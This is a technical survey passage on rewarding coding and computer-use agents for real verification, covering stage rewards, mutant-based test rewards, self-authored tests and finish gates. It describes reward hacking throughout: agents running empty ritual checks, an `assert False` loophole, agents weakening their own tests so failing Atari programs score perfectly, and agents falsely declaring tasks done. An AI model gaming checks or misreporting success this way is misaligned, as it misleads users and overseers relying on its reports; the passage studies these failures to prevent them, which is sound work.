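1. **Plan.** The agent explores the project and writes a plan with stages such as reproducing the bug, fixing it and verifying the fix.
2. **State the conditions.** A strong language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for statements that a computer can check, and lists what each stage must establish.
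3. **Assign the steps.** A language model assigns each step of the rollout to a stage.
4. **Score the stages.** A stage scores +1 if it established what it had to, and −1 otherwise. Code checks the conditions it can decide, and a language model judges the rest from the recorded commands and outputs. A statement that tests passed does not count as evidence that they ran.
5. **Add the outcome.** The outcome is worth +1 or −1. The stage score moves this by 0.5 in a passing rollout and by 0.2 in a failing one.
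6. **Penalise empty steps.** Fixed rules flag steps that contribute nothing and lower their reward to −1, unless it is already lower.
7. **Select the groups.** The stage scores and penalties apply only if 0% or at least 75% of the group's rollouts pass. In all other groups, each step receives the outcome alone.
8. **Normalise within stages.** The method compares each step with the steps that belong to the same stage in other rollouts, so it compares verification with verification.

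The selected groups are those where the outcome reward gives little or no useful signal. In them, a step can receive these rewards:

| Outcome | Stage succeeded | Stage failed | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Tests failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Six rules flag empty steps. They cover the third consecutive run of a command, a command repeated in a stage where nothing has changed, commands that do nothing (such as `true` or `sleep`), shell commands that print fixed text, scripts that do the same, and steps before the end that take no action.

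When every rollout fails, the 0.2 limit does not keep the effect of stage rewards small, because the method still divides by the standard deviation. Four steps with rewards of −0.8, −0.8, −1.2 and −1.2 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, as in the simple bonus example. In those groups, protection against gaming depends on accurate stage scores and the penalties.

The penalties are strongest in successful rollouts. If nine steps in a stage earn 1.5 and one repeated command earns −1, the repeated command gets an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33. In a failed stage of a failed rollout, a flagged step gets the same −1.2 as the steps around it, so the penalty has no effect.

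The rules also catch only the most obvious empty checks. For example, `assert callable(wrapper.flush)` breaks none of the rules, although it passes on the original buggy code. But the rules can penalize an agent for rerunning a test to find out whether it is flaky.

#### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way.

| Benchmark | 9B before (%) | 9B after (%) | 27B before (%) | 27B after (%) |
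|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16.1 | 29.5 | 69.6 | 77.3 |

Some of the smaller model's gain may come from learning to work in the scaffold. In a different setup, Luo and colleagues measured 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified for the same 9B model before they trained it.

In a shorter comparison on the 9B model, training with outcome reward alone improved results on SWE-bench Verified for about 15 steps, then fell back to roughly the starting level by step 20. Lean4AgenticRL improved throughout the 30 steps, passed the best outcome-only result within 10 steps, and also did better on terminal tasks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding verification, because Lean4AgenticRL also scores every other stage and normalises differently. The early decline suggests that outcome-only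 training was unstable in this setup, which makes it a weak baseline.

When trained without the penalties, the 9B model reached 49.4% after 30 steps, compared with 56.0% for the full method. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with the full method. Repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model, while the full method almost eliminated them. The model trained without penalties still did better than the untrained model's 44.0%, so the stage rewards appear to have helped despite the repeated commands.

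The quality of the stage scores is harder to establish. A Claude model reviewed 5,912 of them and judged 4.8% to be wrong. A score can also look correct when the solution is wrong, as happened in a task to generate every legal chess move using only text substitutions. After 80 training steps, the 27B model ran a real check, comparing its moves with those of an established chess library in 50 positions. It found no errors, and its final verification stage scored +1. But the solution failed two of the four official tests because it let a player castle out of check, a mistake the comparison did not expose.

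### Comparing rollouts with the same outcome

In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues have the model in training compare whole rollouts of the same task, rather than attaching a reward to any particular command. Hidden tests sort eight rollouts into passes and failures. The model then compares pairs within each group, with access to the commands, shortened outputs and the reference fix, but not the agent's reasoning.

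The model compares two failed rollouts and picks the one that made more useful progress towards the real bug, rating the preference as slight, clear or strong. The criteria in its instructions include the evidence the agent gathered, the direction of its edits and whether its failure was recoverable. The instructions also provide counts of commands run before and after the last edit, and a note that repeated actions are usually a bad sign. A statistical procedure turns the model's verdicts into a score q between −1 and +1 for each rollout, with scores near the average set to zero.

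The score then adjusts the outcome reward:

reward for passing work = 1 + a1 × q

reward for failing work = a0 × q

The constants a0 and a1 set how far the adjustment can go. The lowest possible reward for passing work is 1 − a1, when q is −1. The highest for failing work is a0, when q is +1. Passing work always scores higher if

1 − a1 > a0, or a0 + a1 < 1

In the main experiments, a0 was 0.15 and a1 was 0, so failed rollouts scored between −0.15 and 0.15, and every passing rollout scored 1. Wu and colleagues subtracted the mean score of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation, so the adjustment stayed small even when every rollout failed.

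| Model and training steps | Outcome reward alone (%) | With comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 |

These are averages of three evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. The comparisons added about 20% to training time, but training longer with outcome reward did not make up the difference. Random adjustments of the same size gave 30.9%, no better than outcome reward alone, so the model's preferences carried some useful information. Their agreement with a stronger model's verdicts was far from perfect, with F1 scores generally about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1, and fell somewhat late in training.

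Better checking probably explains little of the gain. The post-edit test rate rose only from 0.301 to 0.311, which could be due to chance with 1,500 runs per method. The average number of tests per run rose from 0.747 to 0.797, or one more test in every 20 runs. The share of duplicate commands stayed at about 21%. The share of search results that led to an edit rose more, from 0.465 to 0.494, which suggests that the agents became slightly better at finding the right code.

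### What the ordering condition protects

The condition a0 + a1 < 1 guarantees that a failed rollout, however good its checks look, never scores higher than a passing rollout of the same task. Without it, an agent could score higher with well-tested wrong code than with untested correct code.

The simple 0.2 bonus already guarantees that passing work scores higher than failing work, since failing work earns at most 0.2 and passing work at least 1. That did not prevent any of the problems with the bonus, because the guarantee has no effect when all four rollouts fail or all four pass. GRPO can still give a ritual an advantage of +1 in the first case and correct work an advantage of −1 in the second. Wu and colleagues avoid the second problem by setting a1 to 0.

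Even in a group with both outcomes, a failing rollout can rank below a passing one and still earn nearly the same reward. Suppose a0 is 0.9 and a1 is 0, which satisfies the condition. One rollout passes and scores 1, and three fail and score 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. Subtracting the mean of the other rollouts gives the passing one an advantage of 1.00 and the best failure 0.87, so training would reinforce that failure almost as strongly as the correct work.

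The condition also doesn't establish that the extra reward favours good checks. Gwak and Ritter suggest a control that a developer could adapt to test this. It computes the bonuses as usual, then shuffles them among the rollouts that share an outcome. The group keeps the same set of rewards, but the bonuses no longer depend on what the agent did in each rollout. If the shuffled version trains an equally good model, the agent learned nothing about checking from the bonus.

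### Outcome reward alone and the cost of extra checks

Outcome reward can increase checking even without a bonus for it. Ye and colleagues based the reward only on whether hidden tests passed, and the average number of different checks after the last edit rose by 0.5 per run. Success on DeepSWE rose from 10.0% to 21.7% during the same training. They kept only tasks that a strong model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and they ran 32 rollouts per task.

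Both choices reduce the need for a bonus by making it less likely that every rollout in a group has the same outcome. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, every rollout fails in 43% of groups of 8 but only 3% of groups of 32. The larger groups require four times as many rollouts per task, but the extra signal comes from correct work, so an agent cannot get it by running an empty command.

More checking is not always better. Each check takes time and fills the model's context, and an agent near its step limit may not finish the work. A check can also raise a false alarm that leads the agent to break correct code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check flags half of all wrong results and 10% of correct ones, and that the agent then repairs half of the flagged wrong results and breaks half of the flagged correct ones. Checking would then break more results than it repairs if fewer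 than one in six were wrong to begin with.

| Right before the check | Gained through repairs (points) | Lost through false alarms (points) | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 81.0% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 88.0% |

The same check helps the weaker agent slightly and harms the stronger one. With outcome reward alone, the stronger agent's average reward falls by 0.02 when it runs the check. With a 0.2 bonus for running the check, it rises by 0.18, so training would favour the check even though it makes the work worse. A smaller bonus reduces this conflict, but only if the advantage calculation does not scale it up.

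## Rewarding tests that reject wrong code

A developer can reward an agent for how well its test detects wrong code, rather than for running a test. The training software collects patches that fail the hidden tests, runs the agent's own test on each one, and rewards the agent according to how many the test rejects. On the Django flush bug, an assertion that `wrapper.flush` is callable would earn no reward, because it passes even when `flush` does nothing. The counting script would earn one because it fails on such a patch.

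Mohsin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model this way. They built a search that produced good runs, trained the model to imitate those runs, and then used reinforcement learning to reward its tests.

### Searching with and without the patch

Asking the agent to review its own work did not help. After the agent submitted a patch, a prompt told it, up to three times, to assume the patch was wrong and look for the fault. Between 78% and 85% of these reviews changed no code. With these reviews, the agent solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% in single attempts without review, and took 4.6 times as many steps.

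The search described earlier, which solved 52.8% compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, instead scores each patch on the results of running the reproduction script with and without that patch.

| With the patch | Without the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail, and the existing tests pass and the script runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
| Pass | Fail, but one of those two conditions is missing | 1.0 |
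| Pass | No usable result | 0.3 |
| Pass | Pass | 0 |

A score of at least 1.0 ends the search. Without this early stop, the search solved just as many issues but needed 728 steps per solved issue instead of 503. When the search kept trying a location after the script had passed on both versions, the success rate fell to 51.2%. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) had earlier chosen among 40 patches in a similar way, by running generated tests with and without each patch.

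### Imitating the better runs

Mohsin and colleagues collected 5,061 runs on 230 of the 500 issues and trained the model to imitate them. Better runs counted for more:

weight = quality × (1 + novelty) × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − min(1, steps/120)))

Quality is 1 for a patch that passed the hidden tests and that the search either selected or scored at 1.0 or higher. It drops to 0.6 or 0.25 for weaker evidence. Novelty is higher for runs that explored, for instance by recovering after the search had ruled out a location. A run with a quality of 1, a novelty of 0.6 and 60 steps has a weight of 1 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. A run with the lowest quality, no novelty and 120 steps has a weight of 0.25, an eighth as much.

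On the other 270 issues, imitation raised first-attempt success (pass@1) from 31.9% to 35.2%. Imitation with equal weight on every run reached 33.7%, so the weighting accounts for about four more solved issues. Imitation did not teach the model to write stricter tests. The median test contained no assertions before or after this stage.

### The reward for a patch and its test

Reinforcement learning then trained the model on both the patch and the test:

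1. The model makes six rollouts of an issue, each with a patch and a test.
2. The software makes eight mutants (deliberately faulty copies) of each patch. Some come from fixed rules and others from a separate Claude model.
3. The agent sees which mutants survived its test and can revise the patch or the test, for up to three rounds.
4. For scoring, the software drops any mutant that passes the hidden tests and adds the wrong patches from the other rollouts.
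5. The test runs on all these wrong patches. A patch counts as detected only if an assertion fails.

The reward combines four terms:

reward = 3 × correct + test score + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

test score = share of wrong patches detected + 0.5 if it detects them all + agreement

The first term is 1 if the agent's patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The edit term rewards well-placed edits, and the process term rewards reproducing the bug first. Both range from 0 to 1. The agreement term is −0.5 if the test accepts a patch that fails the hidden tests, −0.25 if it rejects a patch that passes them, and 0 if the results match.

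Suppose one rollout has a wrong patch and a perfect test, with full marks for edit and process. Another has a correct patch but a useless test that detects nothing and wrongly rejects the patch, and it earns nothing for edit or process:

wrong patch, perfect test: 0 + (1 + 0.5 + 0) + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1

correct patch, useless test: 3 + (0 + 0 − 0.25) + 0 + 0 = 2.75

These are the highest reward for a wrong patch and the lowest for a correct one, so the reward satisfies the ordering condition. But if three of the six rollouts have a wrong patch with perfect tests and the other three have a correct patch with useless tests, GRPO gives the text of the perfect tests an advantage of −1 and that of the useless tests +1. The model would learn to write correct patches but worse tests. When all six patches are wrong, differences in reward come mostly from the tests, so good tests can get a positive advantage.

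### Credit for individual assertions

A single score for the whole test does not show which of the model's assertions detected a wrong patch. Mohsin and colleagues therefore divide the credit for each detected patch among the assertions that detect it. In the date-formatting example, a correct patch gives "5 mars 2026" in French and "5. März 2026" in German. Suppose there are three wrong patches: A leaves the French date in English, B leaves the German date in English, and C adds a leading zero to the French date.

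| Assertion | Detects | Credit before scaling | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isinstance(fr, str)` | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| `"mars" in fr` | A | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| `fr == "5 mars 2026"` | A, C | 0.5 + 1 | 0.50 |
| `"März" in de` | B | 1 | 0.33 |

Two assertions share the credit for A. Dividing each assertion's credit by the total of 3 makes the credits add up to 1. The real method also weights different classes of fault. Python normally stops a test at its first failed assertion, so the software has to run the assertions separately to fill in such a table.

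If the rollout's advantage is positive, and either the patch is correct or the test detects every wrong patch, the tokens of an assertion get

advantage = rollout advantage × (1 + β × credit)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With a rollout advantage of 1 and β also 1 (illustrative values), the exact comparison gets 1.5 and the type check gets 1. Training still reinforces the type check, only less.

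*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives redundant tests negative credit. Each test's credit is the number of mutants it is the first to detect, minus the average of that number across all the tests. If the four assertions above were separate tests in that order, they would detect 0, 1, 1 and 1 new faults, and the type check would get −0.75. Credit depends on the order of the tests. If the exact comparison came before the "mars" test, the "mars" test would detect no new faults. *MIST-RL* (2026) also rewards only newly detected mutants and penalises redundant tests, but it generates the tests one at a time.

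On a benchmark of unit tests for single functions, Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model detected 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while MIST-RL detected 31.3% with an average of 4.67. Huang and colleagues' model is given the correct implementation when it writes the tests. A coding agent has only its own patch, which may be wrong, so it can't safely use that code to determine the tests' expected values.

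### Results on 270 held-out issues

| Measure (%) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 31.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Solved by at least one of eight attempts | 46.7 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| Solved by the attempt the model's tests select | 33.5 | 38.5 | 50.5 |
| Correct patches accepted | 68.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 30.0 | 27.0 | 12.6 |
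| Accepted patches that are correct | 23.5 | 26.8 | 41.7 |

Mohsin and colleagues call the last row verifier precision. Its values are low largely because few of the judged patches were correct (about 10–12%, if the last three rows describe the same patches). The likelihood ratio of a pass, which does not depend on that share, measures how many times as likely a correct patch is to pass as an incorrect one. It rose from 2.3 before training to 6.3 after. If half of all patches were correct, a patch that passed would have had a 69% chance of being correct before training and an 86% chance after.

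The median test now had 11 assertions, although it had shrunk from 42 lines to 33. First-attempt success rose by 7.8 points after imitation, both on the 90 issues from projects absent from training and across all 270.

Mohsin and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward changed, all starting from the imitation-trained model.

| Reward | Solved on the first attempt (%) | Accepted patches that are correct (%) |
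|---|---|---|
| Correct patch only | 39.6 | 28.5 |
| Correct patch and test score | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| Full reward, with credit per assertion | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| Full, with equal credit for every assertion | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Full, with credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| Full, with crashes counted as detections | 39.6 | 33.0 |
| Full, with mutants from fixed rules only | 40.4 | 35.0 |
| Full, without mutants | 38.1 | 29.5 |

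Rewarding correct patches alone produced more than half of the gain in solved issues but barely improved the tests. Rewarding the test score raised precision by 9.9 points but solved issues by only 1.1 points. The shuffled version, which gave the same total credit, did much worse on precision, so the credit has to go to the assertions that detect something. The evidence on repairs is weaker, because the full reward beat the reward for correct patches alone by only 3.4 points, or about nine issues out of 270, and most neighbouring rows differ by less.

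Models learned more from harder mutants. A model trained only on mutants from fixed rules learned to detect all of them on every training issue, but only 66% of fresh mutants. A model trained with mutants from the separate Claude model detected every mutant on 88% of training issues and 85% of fresh ones.

### Tests that reject too much

An agent can exploit this reward by writing a test that runs the changed code and then executes `assert False`. The test fails on every wrong patch, so it gets 1 for detection and another 0.5 for detecting them all. If the agent's own patch is correct, the test loses only 0.25 for rejecting it and scores 1.25. A test that accepts the correct patch and detects seven of eight wrong ones scores 0.875. If the agent's patch is wrong, `assert False` gets the maximum of 1.5 because it rejects the patch, as the hidden tests do.

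Mohsin and colleagues say the agreement penalty stops an always-failing test from appearing to distinguish correct patches from wrong ones, but by this arithmetic the penalty is too small. The model did not seem to learn to write such tests, since its tests accepted more correct patches as training went on, but it might still learn to in a longer run. In a separate experiment, penalizing individual assertions for rejecting correct patches raised acceptance of correct alternatives from 78% to 84% and left first-attempt success about the same (43.3%).

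*ExecCritic* closes the loophole by rewarding a test only if it fails on the original code and passes with the reference fix. `assert False` earns 0 because it rejects the reference fix. A test that meets both conditions earns 0.2, 0.5 or 1 depending on its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects. The full reward requires a perfect score on up to eight patches.

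Both rewards depend on the hidden tests to label patches right or wrong. The faulty Qwen patch for the flush bug passes Django's own test, so Mohsin and colleagues' reward would count it as correct and give it 3 points. If the agent had paired it with the counting script, which rightly rejects it, the agent would lose 0.25 for the script. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared patches from two training collections with their reference fixes and judged 6.9% and 5.4% of them to be wrong.

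The trained tests were weakest on wrong patches written by other systems. Of these patches, 26% passed, compared with 78% of correct alternatives, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of only 3. On SWE-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 15.7% to 20.2%, but the share of accepted patches that were correct rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%. The model solved no DeepSWE tasks before or after training. The 270 issues were not entirely new, because Mohsin and colleagues had studied failures on all 500 while designing the method.

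### Training code and tests in alternate turns

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. The model writes a program, then writes test cases with expected outputs, receives the results of running the tests, and revises the program. Training allowed three such turns.

Every token gets an outcome reward for the final program, and each turn adds its own reward. The first program earns the share of hidden tests it passes, and each later program earns its improvement over the previous one. A testing turn earns the share of its test cases that the reference solution passes, plus the improvement in the next program.

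Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests. The model then writes five test cases, four of them correct, and its second program passes 70%. The first program's turn earns 0.4. The testing turn earns 1.1, which is 0.8 for the share of correct tests plus 0.3 for the improvement from the first program to the second. The second program's turn earns 0.3 for the same improvement. A program earns nothing from the tests written after it, because otherwise the model could gain reward by writing obviously broken code that is easy to judge.

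A test case that repeats an example from the problem statement is correct, so it earns full marks even if every wrong program passes it. The reward favours tests that expose errors only by crediting improvement in the next program, so it encourages detection much less directly than Mohsin and colleagues' reward does.

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the model solved 34.8% with its first program and 38.7% after 25 turns. The same base model solved 32.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning with one program per problem. During training, the share of correct test cases rose from about 50% to nearly 88%.

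| Turn rewards added to the outcome reward | LiveCodeBench, 8 turns (%) | CodeContests, 8 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| For tests | 36.8 | 27.8 |
| For programs | 38.0 | 28.2 |
| For both | 37.7 | 30.4 |

Rewarding correct test cases helped little by itself. Combined with the reward for better programs, it improved results on CodeContests, a second set of programming problems, but not on LiveCodeBench. Jin and colleagues also split the writing of programs and tests between the trained and untrained models. After eight turns, the untrained model solved 31.8% of LiveCodeBench with its own tests and 33.8% with the trained model's tests. The trained model solved 36.8% with the untrained model's tests, so most of the gain came from writing better programs.

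### When the agent can rewrite its own score

All of these training methods use hidden tests or a reference solution to determine the reward. Rewarding a patch for passing the agent's own test would take fewer resources, but the agent could then raise its score by weakening the test.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent edit both a program that played an Atari game and the tests that scored the program, over ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the program actually played. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

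In all 35 combinations of model and game, the agent gave its own program a final score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program scored 0 in the game, where random play scored 68. Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it while their tests still passed.

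Rules about the tests did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that forbade edits that weakened a test and, separately, another that required each program to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of six models wrote worse Breakout programs than they did with no rule. The agents could make a test stricter about situations that hardly mattered in the game.

A hidden comparison between the new program and the previous one worked best. The agent learned only whether the software had accepted its edit, and the software discarded clearly worse programs along with their tests. With the same number of proposed edits, the average Breakout score rose from 7.7 without protection to 15.4 with the hidden comparison. However, a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection reached 13.9, so most of that gain did not require a hidden comparison.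 The hidden comparison also made mistakes, such as accepting an edit that looked better on its sample of games but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what any rule can achieve with only the evidence the agent can see:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

Here D is the total variation distance between the evidence that good edits produce and the evidence that bad edits produce. It ranges from 0, when the two look identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If an agent's tests pass equally often on good and bad edits and there is no other evidence, D is 0, and no threshold or extra review can do better than guessing. Good self-written tests can make D large, so the result does not rule out self-checking, but it does mean that a training reward needs a source of evidence the agent can't rewrite.

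### Whether better tests cause better repairs

ExecCritic measures how tests affect patches by keeping the repairing agent the same and changing only which agent writes its test. This gives more direct evidence than a correlation between good tests and good patches, which could arise because agents that write better tests are also better at programming. The testing agent never sees the patch, and the repairing agent can't edit the test but can revise its patch up to five times.

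| Who wrote the test | Tests that fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix (%) | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 |
| Untrained Qwen model | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| Trained Qwen model | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| The hidden tests | – | 69.4 |

Better tests caused better repairs, and bad tests made repairs worse by steering the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Repairs scored 6.8 points higher with the trained model's tests than with the untrained model's, and 2.9 points higher than with no test, though some of the 2.9 points may come from the extra attempts at revision. The testing agent had trained only on Python, and its tests met the standard in the second column for 66.7% of Rust issues but only 2.4% of Java issues. ExecCritic did not measure repairs in Rust or Java.

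Mohsin and colleagues got a similar result when they used tests to choose among finished patches. The untrained model wrote all the patches, and replacing its tests with the trained model's raised success from 31.9% to 36.5%. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they prompted GPT-5.2 to write more test files, but they changed only the number of tests, not their quality. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

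These gains are probably smaller for much stronger models on tasks they usually solve. Mohsin and colleagues' training widened the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong patches from 38 to about 67 percentage points. By the earlier formula for picking between two attempts, that improvement adds 6.4 points to the success rate of an agent that is right 32% of the time, but only 2.6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Stronger models also write better tests before this training, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

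Better tests may have more room to improve results on harder tasks. In ExecCritic, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Feedback from the hidden tests raised the Pro rate to 73.4%. The generated tests probably helped less on Pro because each covered one behaviour, and a typical Pro issue has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for a typical Verified issue. Rewarding a strong model for detecting a wider range of wrong patches might close some of the gap with the hidden tests, but none of these experiments trained a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors in the hidden tests would also matter more with a strong model, because mislabelled patches make up a larger share of the apparent failures when the agent rarely makes mistakes.

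## Checking the final screen and system state in computer-use tasks

A computer-use agent rarely has a test suite to run, and its easiest check, looking for signs of success in the final screenshot, can miss failures. Most tasks concern what the software has stored, such as a file, a setting or a database record, and Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that different stored states can produce the same pixels. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may hold a formula or a typed number. If the task was to insert a formula, the screenshot is no evidence of success, because it would look the same either way.

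### How unfinished work can look finished

The most common problem is a change that exists only on the screen. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide (a template for other slides) and declared the task done, but the number was still grey because the agent had overlooked a second master. After it changed both, the screen looked right and the agent declared success again, but it had not saved the file, so the copy on disk still had the old colour.

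A web page can hold unapplied changes in the same way. One task in *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows three similar small tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to late payments in euros and press that table's own Apply button. The filter boxes it filled in will read "Late" and "EUR" even if it forgets the button or filters Orders by mistake, so an agent that checks only those boxes would miss either error.

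Han and colleagues note that the screen can lag behind an action, so an immediate screenshot may not show the result. The screen can also show success too early. Some web pages display "Saved" before the server has replied, and the request can still fail. In an example from *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a dialog closes when the agent clicks "Add extension", but that does not confirm that the browser has loaded the extension. The extension's icon in the toolbar is better evidence.

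### How often agents fail to commit a change

ComponentBench contains 2,910 short tasks built around 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers and sliders. People average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task. A program checks the committed end state, so a correct selection doesn't count until the agent applies it. In an invoice task where the agent must filter one of three tables, the program also checks that the other two remain unfiltered.

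Guan and colleagues sorted the failures by cause in two ways. They applied fixed rules to the logs of 8,864 failed attempts by five models, and had a language model read 2,752 failed attempts by one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Cause of failure | Fixed rules, five models (%) | Language model, one model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not commit or confirm the change | 11.6 | 20.0 |
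| It missed the target or used the wrong one of several | 11.2 | 31.6 |
| It lost an open menu, editor or selection before committing | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| It did not know the procedure for that control | 9.6 | 24.1 |
| It could not set a slider or similar control to the right value | 20.2 | No such category |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the columns cover different models and categories, but missing commits are a substantial cause of failure in both columns. Each ComponentBench page displays a banner when the agent reaches the correct state, which ordinary software doesn't do, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents would have reported these failures as successes.

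The results also suggest that reading the page's structure helps an agent find the right control. On moderately cluttered pages, average success fell by 14.3 percentage points for agents that received only screenshots and by 0.2 points for agents that also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's controls that screen readers use. The agents with the tree used it to act as well as to check, so the difference doesn't measure the value of checking alone.

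Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, studied real requests from eight blind people, who gave a desktop agent 1,258 commands in 12 applications over three weeks. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them, and the researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. About a third of all attempts ended in partial completion, meaning the agent finished at least one required step but not the whole task.

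Termination failures made up 410 of the 2,148 partial completions, or 19.1%. For GPT-5 alone, the share was 17.6%. The 410 cases were 6.5% of all 6,290 attempts. This category includes agents that stopped too early, continued without achieving anything or repeated the same action. Kodandaram and colleagues don't report these separately, so 19.1% is not a rate of false success.

One request was to save a Word document as a PDF. The agent opened the export option and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. An error like this is especially harmful to someone who can't see the screen and has to rely on the agent's report.

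### From end conditions to the final report

An agent can avoid most of these traps by checking the stored result in a fixed order:

1. List every end condition in the request before acting. In the blind users' study, 22.4% of partial completions lost at least one requirement along the way. Asked for Arial at size 14, for example, an agent might change the font and forget the size.
2. Commit the change with Save, Apply, OK or Send, and wait for the screen to settle.
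3. Reload the page or reopen the file, so that the software has to fetch the stored version. Reloading can repeat some actions, such as a payment, so after a purchase it is safer to open the order history.
4. Read the stored result. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds separate verifiers, reads saved files, the databases in which applications keep their settings, and the page structure available through a browser's debugging tools.
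5. Look for unwanted side effects, such as an overwritten file or a second copy of an order.
6. Report what the stored result shows, and name any condition that remains unchecked.

*UI-Mate* (2026) builds training tasks whose completion tests, like fail-to-pass tests in coding, must fail on the starting state and pass on a reference finished state. This rule is also useful for the fourth step. An agent has no reference state, but it can run its intended check before doing any work to confirm that the check fails.

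Suppose a user has a 12-page document, `report.odt`, open in LibreOffice Writer. The user asks the agent to change the date on the title page to 5 March 2026, save the document and export it as `report.pdf` in the same folder. That folder already contains an older `report.pdf`.

| Step | Perfunctory check | Substantive check |
|---|---|---|
| List the end conditions | A PDF called `report.pdf` exists, which was true at the start | Both files must contain the new date, and a search for it finds nothing before the edit |
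| Commit | The export window shows PDF as the format | The PDF's modification time is later than the edit |
| Reopen | The document still open in Writer shows the new date | The agent opens `report.pdf` itself and finds the date on the title page |
| Read the stored files | A folder listing includes `report.pdf` | A text search finds the date in both files, and the PDF has 12 pages |
| Look for side effects | The screen shows no error message | Only the two files have changed, and the rest of the text matches the original |
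| Report | "Exported successfully" matches the closed dialog | Each statement in the report matches a result from the stored files |

With access to a command line, the agent can run much of this in a few seconds:

```
touch /tmp/start                                         # before the first action
# ... edit, save and export ...
pdfinfo report.pdf | grep Pages                          # should be 12
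pdftotext report.pdf - | grep -c "5 March 2026"          # date in the PDF
unzip -p report.odt content.xml | grep -c "5 March 2026" # date in the document
find . -type f -newer /tmp/start                         # files changed since then
```

The agent searches `report.odt` because Writer exports the version in memory. If the agent forgets to save, the PDF will have the new date but the document on disk will still have the old one. The last command doesn't reveal deleted files, so the agent also needs a folder listing from the start of the task.

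The separate verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) saves effort by looking for a counterexample, since one is enough to show that the work is unfinished. For example, if every slide in a presentation should have notes, the verifier looks for a slide without them and stops when it finds one.

### A finish gate that ignores the agent's account

StateAct builds part of this procedure into the scaffold. Its main agent works mostly through code and hands a task to a screen-based helper only when it has to. When the agent declares it has finished, the scaffold starts a separate checker called the finish gate. The gate receives the user's request and access to the machine, but not the agent's history, plan or reasons for stopping. It can read files, run commands and inspect web pages, but it can't edit files.

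The gate accepts the work only if it finds the result in the place named in the request. In one calendar task, the agent had a file with all 14 events in its downloads folder, but the calendar held only 8. The gate rejected the work because the downloaded copy was not what the user had asked for. After a rejection, the agent gets a description of the problem and can try again, for up to three rounds.

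Yang and colleagues tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long tasks of OSWorld 2.0 and compared the gate's last verdict on each task with the official grade.

| Gate's last verdict | Fully correct tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 0 | 3 |

Eight of the nine rejections were right, but the gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it checked. A perfect result was therefore only about 1.08 times as likely to pass as an imperfect one ((28/29) / (68/76)). This likelihood ratio is close to the 1.04 for passing test runs on BOBA-Bench.

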